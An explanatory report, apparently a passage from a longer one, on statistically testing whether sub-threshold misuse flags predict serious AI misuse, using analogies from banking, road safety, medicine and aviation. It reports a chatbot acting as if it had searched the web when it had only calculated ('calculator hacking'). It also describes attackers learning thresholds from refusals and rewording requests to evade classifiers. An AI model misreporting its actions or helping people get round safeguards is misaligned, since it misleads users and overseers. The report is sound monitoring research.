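With recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a measured rate of 0.19%, the correction gives the true rate of 0.1%. It is much less reliable for serious misuse. In the invented study, only 0.005% of users below the band had a serious outcome. If the company thought its labeller's false-positive rate was 0.10% when it was 0.11%, the error would add about 0.011 percentage points to the estimate, more than twice the true rate.

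It is better to have people check every account the labelling model marks. In the sample of 56,000 accounts, a model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mark about 56 harmless accounts and up to seven serious ones, few enough for people to read carefully. They should also check a random sample of the unmarked accounts, because the model may miss the same disguised attacks as the classifier.

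### How banks test below the line

Banks have run a version of this test for years. Their software alerts investigators to transactions that cross a threshold for signs of money laundering. In "below-the-line" testing, the bank also investigates some transactions that fell just short. *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), recommends that larger institutions consider it. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), reports that the banks whose systems the regulator examined commonly used it. These banks generally reviewed their monitoring systems every 12 to 24 months. One bank let a model dismiss low-risk alerts automatically but checked a sample of them and tracked how many the model had wrongly dismissed.

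The best-documented example is a failure at U.S. Bank, which limited its alerts according to how many investigators it had. From at least 2007, the bank tested samples from just below some of its thresholds. In a 2009 memo, its anti-money-laundering officer reported that 17 of 47 such items had led the bank to file a suspicious activity report with the government. (The memo gives this as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%.) By November 2011, the average share for the four rules the bank tested was between 30% and 80%, according to a statement of facts that the bank agreed with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

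Results like these showed that the thresholds were too high. The bank didn't have enough investigators to lower them, so it stopped the tests in April 2012. An employee wrote in the minutes that a "majority" of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. That claim was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed. In 2018, the bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*.

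An AI company with a small review team could face the same temptation. Before it starts the test, it should decide what result would make it lower a threshold and set aside the staff to review the extra flags. It should also send the results to someone outside the review team, because that team's workload depends on them.

A sample from just below the threshold can't represent everything further down, as the bank's later figures show. When the bank re-examined six months of activity without its earlier limits, it got 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about nine for every 100 alerts. One report can cover several alerts, so this isn't directly comparable with the 30% to 80% from the tests, but suspicious activity was probably much less common further from the threshold. Criminals may also deliberately stay just below the threshold. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) explains that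 a money launderer who knows the threshold would make transactions as large as possible without reaching it. A chatbot user can similarly learn from refusals roughly where the blocking threshold is.

Below-the-line testing shows that companies can routinely review low scores. It does not test prediction, because investigators look at what the customer has already done, and a suspicious activity report isn't proof of a crime. To test prediction, an AI company would have to follow the accounts in its random sample for the same 12 months as its other accounts.

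### Harm off the platform and new accounts

Even a reviewer who reads every conversation can't see a poisoning or a shooting, so the company may miss some serious outcomes. If it misses the same share in both groups, the rate ratio stays correct but the risk estimates are too low. For example, if it learns of only one serious outcome in five, the rate ratio would still be 10, but the true risk in the band would be 0.25% rather than the measured 0.05%.

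The company will probably miss a larger share of cases among people it wasn't already watching, though, since it is less likely to hear about them. To reduce this bias, a separate team could collect serious cases each month from police requests, court records, news reports and tips from other companies, then check whether the people involved had accounts in the study. The team should search equally hard for every person, whatever their score. This would find far fewer cases than searching public records for all million users, but it would be far less intrusive.

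People who change accounts cause a different error. Suppose five of the 49 users with serious outcomes outside the band also had another account in the band. Counting those five as flagged raises the rate ratio from 10 to about 17. If someone opens a new account after the enrolment date, the study may miss the outcome. The company can follow groups of accounts that share a device, phone number or payment card, but it has to apply the same matching rules to everyone. If investigators look for second accounts only when a user has a flag, they will find more outcomes among flagged users because of the extra searching. Shared devices also create false links, for example between family members or students in a library.

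### What could a company randomise?

The cleanest way to separate a flag's predictive power from the effect of acting on it is to leave a random sample of flagged accounts alone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this group a "holdout set" and argue that it can be unethical not to have one. People in the holdout lose the benefit of the score, but without a holdout, decisions about everyone are based on a score that becomes less accurate. Under the paper's assumptions, the total harm grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population 1,000 times as large would have only 100 times the harm.

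This argument is weaker for misuse than for medicine. A patient in a holdout still gets normal care and is the one who bears the risk. If an AI company ignores a flag on someone planning a murder, the risk falls on the victim, who never agreed to take part. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise the same objection to experiments on moderation, and add that malicious users could exploit the randomisation.

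A useful holdout would also have to be very large. Holding out 10% of the accounts in the invented band would cover 2,000 accounts and about one serious outcome, so the company would need about 200,000 flagged accounts in the holdout to observe 100. If the withheld action would have prevented one serious outcome in five, the experiment would allow 20 that the company could have stopped. Few people would accept that if the outcomes were violent, even if the study could save more lives later.

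Some experiments are much easier to defend than others. A provider can randomly choose which low-scoring accounts to review, because nobody loses any protection. If it has more borderline cases than its reviewers can read, they can handle the most urgent first and then choose among similar cases by lottery. The provider can also apply a new measure for sub-threshold flags, such as a more cautious reply, to a random half of flagged accounts first, while keeping existing protections in place for the other half. Bans and police referrals for people who meet the existing thresholds should stay out of any experiment.

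A trial like this could work well for common and less serious outcomes, such as repeated attempts to get around a refusal. Chen and colleagues developed a way to include people who received the intervention in the analysis, by reweighting them to resemble those who did not. In their tests, this method picked the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated group alone. The method needs good estimates of how the intervention changes each person's risk, which would be hard to get for rare attacks. An outside ethics board should approve any trial in advance and be able to stop it early.

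### What the study would cost in privacy

This kind of study requires the company to keep a year or more of scores for people who have done nothing wrong, and to look at some of their conversations. More than 99.9% of the 56,000 accounts in the random sample above belong to harmless users. If a language model labels the accounts first, people review only about 63 of them, plus the sample of unmarked accounts. Some users would also object to the automated reading, though companies' classifiers already read their conversations.

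The researchers can usually work with codes in place of names and account details, while a separate team holds the key and tells them only whether each account had a serious outcome. For most accounts they need only scores and dates, so the company can delete the text unless the account is a case, a control or part of the random sample. The Facebook researchers worked with de-identified data in aggregate and never viewed individual users' records. A study of serious misuse can't avoid individual records entirely, because someone has to read the cases to decide what happened.

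The company should also promise not to punish users for anything that only the study found. Pinterest, for example, uses its system's labels purely for measurement and never to act against a user. Without such a rule, random review would amount to searching people without suspicion, and any resulting bans would change the outcomes the study was trying to measure.

An AI company could not keep that promise in every case, because a reviewer may find a user who is about to kill someone. The company should therefore define an emergency exception before the study begins, use the same threshold for referral as for any other user, and record each case so that the researchers can account for it.

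## How can a trend be tested when serious incidents are rare?

To test whether a rise in flags this spring predicts an increase in serious incidents by autumn, a company has to compare time periods, and most periods contain very few serious incidents or none. Following a million accounts can show whether flagged users are more dangerous than other users, but it can't replace that comparison.

### Twelve years on each side

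Suppose a company averages two serious incidents a year and wants to know whether the rate has doubled. Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The logarithm of the ratio between two such counts has a standard error of about √(1/first count + 1/second count).

Researchers usually want a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For that, the logarithm of 2 has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If the company expects N incidents in the baseline period and 2N in a later period of the same length, then

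log 2 = 2.8 × √(1/N + 1/2N)

which gives an N of about 25. At two incidents a year, the company would need about 12 years of data before the change and another 12 after it. Over shorter periods, only an enormous change would stand out. If there were two incidents one year, there would have to be ten the next before an exact test found the difference significant.

Engineers do similar calculations before they test whether a new road layout reduces crashes. *Planning sample sizes for before-after accident comparisons* (2012) gives a simple method for calculating how much data is needed to detect a proportional change in a Poisson rate. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation suggests that planners with a fixed number of sites can instead calculate how large a change they could detect. With three years of data from before and three from after, the AI company could reliably detect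 a rise only if the rate reached about 3.6 times its old level.

Flags are far more common than serious incidents. About 1,650 flags in each period would be enough to detect a 10% rise with the same power, and a large company might record that many in a day. But a precise count of flags can still be a poor measure of attacks. Suppose a company records 20,000 flags a month, of which 100 come from real attacks. If attacks double, the total rises to 20,100, but two months typically differ by about 200 by chance alone. A stricter classifier can reveal the trend better with fewer flags. If it produced only 400 a month and still caught the same 100 attacks, the doubling would raise the total to 500, an increase of more than three standard errors.

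Flags also arrive in clusters, because one persistent user can trigger hundreds in a day. The Poisson formula then understates how much the total varies by chance. Counting flagged accounts instead of flags reduces this problem, though one person can still open several accounts.

### Periods with no incidents

A company that had no serious incidents last year can't conclude that the risk is zero. If each of n conversations has a chance p of leading to an incident, the chance of no incidents is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use the "rule of three", which sets 3/n as a 95% upper limit on p. By the same rule, a year without incidents is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year. If the true rate is two a year, there is about a 14% chance of a year with none.

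Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events" also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. If an AI company learns of only one in five serious incidents, a year with no known incidents is compatible with a rate of up to 15 a year.

The limit can also be misleading when companies compare products. A new service with no incidents in a million conversations gets an upper limit of three per million, and an established one with none in 100 million gets a limit a hundred times lower. The new service may be just as safe, but there is less evidence about it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this paradox for drugs, where the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.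 It also notes that official guidance advises against estimating a side effect's frequency from voluntary reports. Estimating the rate of AI misuse from news stories would have the same weakness.

### A flag rate that means the same thing each month

Suppose a company's flags rise from 20,000 in January to 27,000 in June, while conversations grow from 10 million to 15 million. The count has risen 35%, but the rate has fallen from 2.0 to 1.8 per 1,000 conversations. The trend can also depend on how exposure is measured. If people start giving the chatbot longer tasks, flags per conversation may rise while flags per message stay the same. The company should choose its main measure of exposure in advance and publish the others beside it, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later.

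Dividing by exposure doesn't help if the classifier itself has changed. To separate changes in the classifier from changes in the traffic, the company can keep a random sample of January's conversations, draw another in June, and score both with both versions of the classifier. These invented results show flags per 1,000 conversations:

| | January's conversations | June's conversations |
|---|---|---|
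| January's classifier | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| June's classifier | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The company's dashboard would show a rise from 2.0 to 3.0, or 50%. But the new classifier flags 40% more of the same January conversations than the old one did, so most of the rise comes from the change of classifier. January's version, kept unchanged for comparison, shows a rise of only 5%. Even with a million conversations in each sample, chance could explain a difference that small.

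A classifier that reads only the text is a better frozen reference than a probe. A probe works only with the chatbot it was trained on, so after replacing that chatbot, the company would have to keep the old one running to process new conversations. Any frozen classifier also becomes worse at recognising attacks as new kinds appear, so from time to time the company has to choose a new reference and run it alongside the old one for several months to connect the two series.

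The company also needs a dated record of everything else that could affect the rate, such as model launches, policy changes, new thresholds and new groups of customers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used automated graders with fixed instructions to measure 20 kinds of misbehavior by ChatGPT itself (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). For a typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model, may explain part of this. A company that recorded only model launches could easily attribute a change in the rate to the wrong cause.

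### A regression that could fail

With a comparable flag rate, the company can test whether it predicts serious incidents some months later. A standard tool is Poisson regression, here with a lag of three months:

log(expected incidents this month) = log(conversations this month) + α + β × log(flag rate three months ago) + γ × L

L is 0 before the launch of a new model and 1 after it, so γ measures any sudden change at the launch. The company would add a similar term for each major change in its record. The important number is β, which relates the flag rate to later incidents. If β is 0, the flag rate does not help predict later incidents. If β is 1, incidents double after the flag rate doubles. If β is 0.8, incidents rise 38% after the flag rate rises 50%.

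The company should decide in advance what result would count as failure. The clearest failure would be if including the flag rate made forecasts no more accurate in later months that the company hadn't used to fit the model. The flags would also fail if the 95% interval for β lay entirely below some value too small to be useful, such as 0.2. An interval from −1 to 3 would mean only that the data were too sparse to show anything, though a company that wanted to keep its flag dashboard might be tempted to describe this as "no evidence against" the flags.

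A positive β could still be misleading. If more capable AI models gradually increase both flags and incidents, the two will rise together even if flags give no early warning, so the statistical model should include a trend over time. The company should also check whether incidents predict flags three months later. If they do so as well as flags predict incidents, flags may be rising because staff look harder after an incident, as near-miss reports rose at mines after a death. The company should choose the lag before looking at the data. If it tries 12 lags and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant when none is real.

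Rare incidents limit this test as well. If the true β is 1 and the flag rate in a typical month is about 30% above or below its average, the company would need about 87 serious incidents for 80% power. At two incidents a year, collecting that many would take about 44 years.

### From near-collisions to collisions

Crashes at a single intersection are also too rare to study quickly, so some road safety researchers measure how close other encounters come to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they approach each other. If two cars are 20 meters apart and closing at 10 meters a second, they will collide in two seconds unless someone brakes or swerves. Researchers call an encounter with a very short time to collision a "traffic conflict".

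They then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest or smallest values in a set of data, to estimate how often the time would reach zero. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual steps. Researchers put a minus sign in front of each time, so that higher numbers are more dangerous and a crash is anything at or above zero. They keep only the conflicts beyond some threshold and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. In this distribution, the chance that a conflict goes beyond the threshold by more than y is

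(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is close to zero, this becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose cameras record 200 conflicts of less than 1.5 seconds in 100 hours, ξ is zero and σ is 0.15 seconds. A crash is 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold, so the chance that a conflict ends in one is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A year has 8,760 hours and therefore about 17,500 such conflicts, so the researchers can forecast 0.8 crashes a year from 100 hours of footage that contains no crashes.

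The forecast is very sensitive to the fitted tail. If σ were 0.18 instead of 0.15, the forecast would be 4.2 crashes a year. With only 200 conflicts, the uncertainty in σ alone gives the forecast a 95% range of about 0.2 to 2.7 crashes a year. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), the method also assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, most conflicts came from impatient but attentive drivers and most crashes came from drivers who had fallen asleep.

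*Road safety of passing maneuvers* credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with a major improvement in 2006, when they linked traffic conflicts to the probability of right-angle crashes at urban intersections without using any crash data. Researchers can therefore test the method against crash records. Suppose it forecasts 0.8 crashes a year at each of 50 intersections, which comes to 200 crashes over five years, give or take about 14 by chance. If the police recorded 300, the method would clearly be underestimating the number of crashes.

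An AI company can't easily run a test like this because it resembles a single intersection whose layout changes every few months. It also lacks a measure like time to collision, which reaches zero when a crash occurs. A classifier score of 1.0 indicates only full confidence in the label given to the text. Even in traffic research, the chance of a conflict is not the same as the chance of a collision, as *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) points out.

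### Forecasting a chatbot's rarest answers

For a chatbot's answers, at least, there is a usable measure of how close a refusal came to being a harmful output. A chatbot's output is partly random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request today might answer the same request tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a request produces a harmful output its "elicitation probability". A refused request with an elicitation probability of 10% was a much nearer miss than one with a probability of one in a billion, although the user sees the same refusal.

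The researchers wanted to estimate how high this probability would be for the most dangerous of many requests, using a much smaller sample. They converted each probability p into an elicitation score:

score = −log(−log p)

A probability of 1% has a score of about −1.5, and a probability of 50% has a score of about 0.4. Let S be the share of requests that score above a given level. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of S falls along a nearly straight line at the highest scores:

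log S = a × score + b

The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the highest score among n requests, they set S to 1/n and extended the line.

Suppose the fitted line for 900 requests has a = −3 and b = −11.3. At S = 1/900, the score is −1.5, so the riskiest request in the sample has about a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. At S = 1/90,000, the score is 0.04, which corresponds to a 38% chance. The company would have good reason to expect a harmful answer among 90,000 requests, even if the model had refused all 900 in the sample.

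To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely several Claude models were to produce a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. By that standard, a forecast of 1% would be accurate if the true value was between 0.1% and 10%. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest.

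Checking for one particular sentence is a poor test of whether a model gives useful help, because the model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which a request in the larger set reached a 50% chance of a harmful answer but none in the sample had.

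Many small risks can also add up, even if no single request looks alarming. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Jones and colleagues suggest that companies could use the highest elicitation probability to monitor a chatbot in use. This would be a much better-founded sub-threshold signal than a middling classifier score, because it measures how close the model came to a harmful answer. But in their experiments, they assume that future requests resemble the sample and that attackers don't adapt to refusals, though real attackers often adapt.

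### Cheaper estimates and larger trials

Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by repeating a request would take tens of thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced this cost with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal computations to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

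weight = chance that the original model writes this answer ÷ chance that the altered model writes it

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. The average weight estimates the original model's risk. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, so 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

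Angell and colleagues also showed that a model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply on another try. When one open model, Llama-3.1-8B, always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A company that estimated the risk for only one wording could therefore badly misjudge it for a user who words the request differently.

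*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of answers are unusually long, 10% of those are extremely long, and 10% of those almost never end, then one answer in 1,000 almost never ends. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations. Because an algorithm generates the prompts, the researchers caution that their results don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

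Methods for estimating the probability of even rarer events can give answers that are too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small models. Some methods never found the event and estimated its probability as zero, while another tended to overestimate it. The method that overestimated could be the better choice when the penalty for underestimating was large. A company watching for catastrophic misuse might reasonably prefer that method too, as long as it knows the estimate is probably too high.

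OpenAI has tried a more direct approach, called deployment simulation, on a much larger scale. Before releasing a model, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations from the previous model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders measured how often the new model misbehaved in these replacements, and the researchers used that rate as a forecast. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to check it. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four models.

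OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that the median forecast of a misbehavior rate was off by a factor of 1.5. Among the kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

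But the simulation did not clearly beat a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and no better on average. It did better on the kinds whose rates changed a lot, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11. Anyone using flags to forecast incidents should make the same comparison, because a forecast of no change can be hard to beat when rates are stable.

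The largest error was a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behavior that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. OpenAI says the method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including one.

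Outsiders can make rougher forecasts without private data. OpenAI found that 95% of predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

All this work forecasts what models will output, not what people will do with those outputs. In the earlier example of the student and the chemist, getting dangerous information is only one of several steps towards a poisoning. A company could forecast its model's harmful answers perfectly and still not know whether serious incidents were about to become more common.

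### When the worst cases are a different kind

Extrapolating from moderate to extreme cases works only if both follow the same trend. Suppose one request in a million comes from a group with a new and very effective way around the safeguards. A sample of 10,000 requests would almost certainly include none of the group's requests, while a sample of ten million would include about ten.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a formula for this situation. If a rare kind of request makes up a share ε of all requests, the chance that a sample of m requests misses it but a deployment of N requests includes it is approximately

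e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

Here mε is 0.01 and Nε is 10, so the chance is about 0.99 × 0.99995, or 99%. The company would fit its line to requests outside the group, and the fit might look excellent. By the rule of three, it would need a sample of about three million requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the group.

The failure also occurs with real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts that were marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk for the worst prompts, in one example by a factor of about 60.

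Other errors can make the forecast too high or too low. The positions that the method assigns to the highest scores make the line slightly too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. If the tail curves, the error can be in either direction. A company can't just add a fixed safety margin, because it doesn't know which error dominates. It also can't rely on a check that the sample resembles its overall traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount at their extremes.

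One solution is to retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the trend line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. The method may be a good way to make a chatbot's failures more predictable, but it can't be applied to the chatbot's users.

Probably the most serious objection to extrapolating from flags to serious misuse is that the two may come from different people. Novelists, students and curious teenagers may produce most sub-threshold flags, while a few skilled attackers who behave quite differently may cause the gravest incidents. In that case, more flags from novelists would improve estimates of the most alarming things novelists are likely to write, but not of what the attackers will do. Extrapolation is more likely to work if serious attackers begin with the same clumsy attempts as everyone else, so the common-cause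 hypothesis is especially important here.

### Substitutes for serious incidents

A company that can't wait for serious incidents can test whether flags predict something more common that lies between the two. It might use attempts that investigators confirm were meant to cause harm, or harmful answers that got past every safeguard. With invented rates, the wait for the 25 baseline events needed to detect a doubling falls from years to days:

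| Outcome | Events a year | Time to collect 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 2 | 12.5 years |
| Confirmed attempts to cause serious harm | 50 | 6 months |
| Harmful answers that passed every safeguard | 600 | 15 days |

Using confirmed attempts would also make the lagged regression practical, because the 87 events it needs would take less than two years to collect. The company should find these attempts through random reviews and outside tips as well as through its classifier. Otherwise, a more sensitive classifier could increase both the number of flags and the number of attempts found, making the two seem related.

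Even if flags predict an intermediate outcome very well, such as confirmed attempts at misuse, they may not predict serious harm, because most of those attempts might come from people without the skill to succeed. The most common outcomes can be tested soonest but are usually the furthest from real harm, so the company has to choose between a faster test and a more relevant one. It could at least check whether its few serious incidents came from the same kinds of user as the attempts.

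A company can use planted test cases to find the smallest rise in attacks that its monitoring can detect. It adds staged attacks to a copy of its recorded traffic, in some months but not others, and asks analysts who see only the flag rate to identify the months with extra attacks. If the analysts can't find 100 planted attacks among 20,000 flags, they would also miss 100 extra real ones. The company can then increase the number until the analysts succeed. The test takes days instead of decades and puts nobody at risk.

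Past surprises can also serve as tests. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this "calculator hacking" before the release. They describe the result as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior.

Planted attacks include only what their writers think of, so a company could pass its own test and still miss a new kind of attack. Planted attacks also can't show whether flags give early warning of serious misuse, because the testers decide whether a staged attacker makes clumsy attempts before a serious one, and real attackers may skip the clumsy attempts.

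## If the number of sub-threshold flags falls, has the danger fallen?

If a company finds that sub-threshold flags predict serious misuse, it may try to reduce the number of flags. This might do nothing about the danger, just as better gloves might do nothing about the danger at a badly run mine. Acting on a predictor can even make things worse, as a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s showed.

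### A good predictor and a bad target

After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra, irregular beats are more likely to die. Doctors therefore often prescribed drugs that suppress those beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs. The researchers chose patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned 755 to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo.

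After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on the placebo had died, according to Journal Watch (1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but there was about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Fainting, further heart attacks and non-fatal episodes of dangerously fast rhythm were about equally common in both groups, so the extra deaths could not have been predicted from non-fatal events.

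The trial shows that even a well-established predictor can improve while deaths more than double. It doesn't show that suppressing a predictor always backfires. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the trial's results to heart conditions it had not studied, and a chatbot is much further from what the trial studied than those conditions are.

A "surrogate endpoint" is a measure that medical researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* lists criteria that Prentice proposed in 1989 for a valid surrogate. One is that the surrogate must relate to the true outcome in the same way whether or not people receive the treatment. In the heart trial, a steady heartbeat produced by a drug was less reassuring than one that occurred naturally.

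Sub-threshold flags could fail in the same way. Suppose accounts with few flags are usually safe, and a company then trains its chatbot to change the subject whenever a user mentions violence. Most accounts would then have few flags, including those of people planning attacks, so a low count would no longer be good evidence that an account is safe.

Reducing a predictor helps when the events it counts are steps towards the harm. A nuclear plant that repairs its faulty generators reduces both its precursor count and its chance of core damage. If a company stops its chatbot from answering dangerous requests, attackers get less help. Steering novelists away from questions about poisons would reduce flags without making attacks any harder. Before a company tries to reduce a kind of flag, it should ask how doing so would stop someone from causing harm. It should then judge the result by confirmed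 attempts or harmful answers, not by the number of flags.

### How the count can fall while the danger doesn't

Even if a company never tries to reduce its flags, the count can fall for many reasons.

| Why the count falls | Effect on the danger | How the company could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers give up | Falls | Random reviews and outside tips also find fewer attempts |
| The company retrains its classifier to ignore fiction | None, if the classifier still catches the same attacks | Score the same conversations with both versions |
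| The company raises the threshold for recording a flag | None, or rises if nobody examines the missing cases | Keep a dated record of thresholds |
| The company lowers its blocking threshold, so some sub-threshold flags become blocks | May fall | Count blocks as well as flags |
| Users learn to phrase requests differently | None, or rises | Review low-scoring conversations at random |
| Users move to another AI model | None, or rises | Usually impossible from the company's own records |

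Users can learn to phrase requests differently by watching what the chatbot refuses. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes research in which attackers used refusals as hints. Users can also switch to an open-weight model, which they can download and run on their own computers, where no company checks their conversations.

Suppose 1,000 people a month use a chatbot to prepare serious harm, and the classifier flags 600 of them. Over the next year, 300 move to an open-weight model, and 400 learn to phrase their requests to avoid detection, so the classifier flags only 10% of these people. The other 300 carry on as before, and the classifier still flags 60% of them. The company now flags 40 + 180 = 220 people a month, or 63% fewer. But 1,000 people are still preparing serious harm, and the classifier now misses 480 of those on the platform, up from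 400.

The number of flags can also rise because detection has improved. If a better classifier had flagged 900 of the original 1,000 people instead of 600, the count would have risen by 50%, while the number of people missed would have fallen from 400 to 100.

### When the count becomes a target

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Workplace injury rates are a well-known example. If a manager's bonus depends on a low injury rate, the manager can make the workplace safer or discourage people from reporting injuries, and discouraging reports is usually easier. This may have happened at construction companies that aimed for zero injuries, since their efforts were associated with a greater risk of deaths.

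Near-miss counts are even easier to distort because a near miss usually injures no one and damages no machine. American mines seem to have left many near misses unreported until after a death, so a manager who wanted a low count could have had one without changing anything.

Automated flags avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on someone who might fear losing their job. But people still choose the threshold, decide how long to keep the records and judge which cases are serious. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies make their rules for suppressing alerts open to audit, and never use them to hide severe cases or new kinds of anomaly. Automated monitoring also misses a lot. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

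If companies publish their flag counts, the public may punish those that search hardest for misuse. Suppose one company's chatbot has 1,000 would-be attackers and flags 600 of them, while another's has 1,500 and flags 300. The second company would appear to have half as much misuse, although it misses 1,200 attackers and the first misses only 400.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give an example of how much a count can depend on what people report. They searched a public database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But when they estimated the number of harmful conversations behind those entries, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of that increase probably came from a few entries that each covered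 many conversations, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company that discloses a large number can therefore make its product seem suddenly more dangerous.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

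The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, doesn't use these reports to penalise people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as the violation was not deliberate and the pilot meets certain other conditions.

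These protections remove some of the reasons to keep quiet, but reporting is still mostly voluntary, so the reports don't provide a reliable count. The system is much better at revealing hazards, such as a confusing approach chart, than at measuring how common they are.

AI companies could set up a similar system for reporting safeguard failures. An engineer who found that a certain kind of role-play got past a classifier could report it to an independent body, which could remove the details and warn other companies. Attackers often try several companies' models, so reporting a near miss at one company could prevent harm at another. The body would have to keep the technique confidential. Aviation rarely has this problem, because reporting a hazard such as a confusing chart doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

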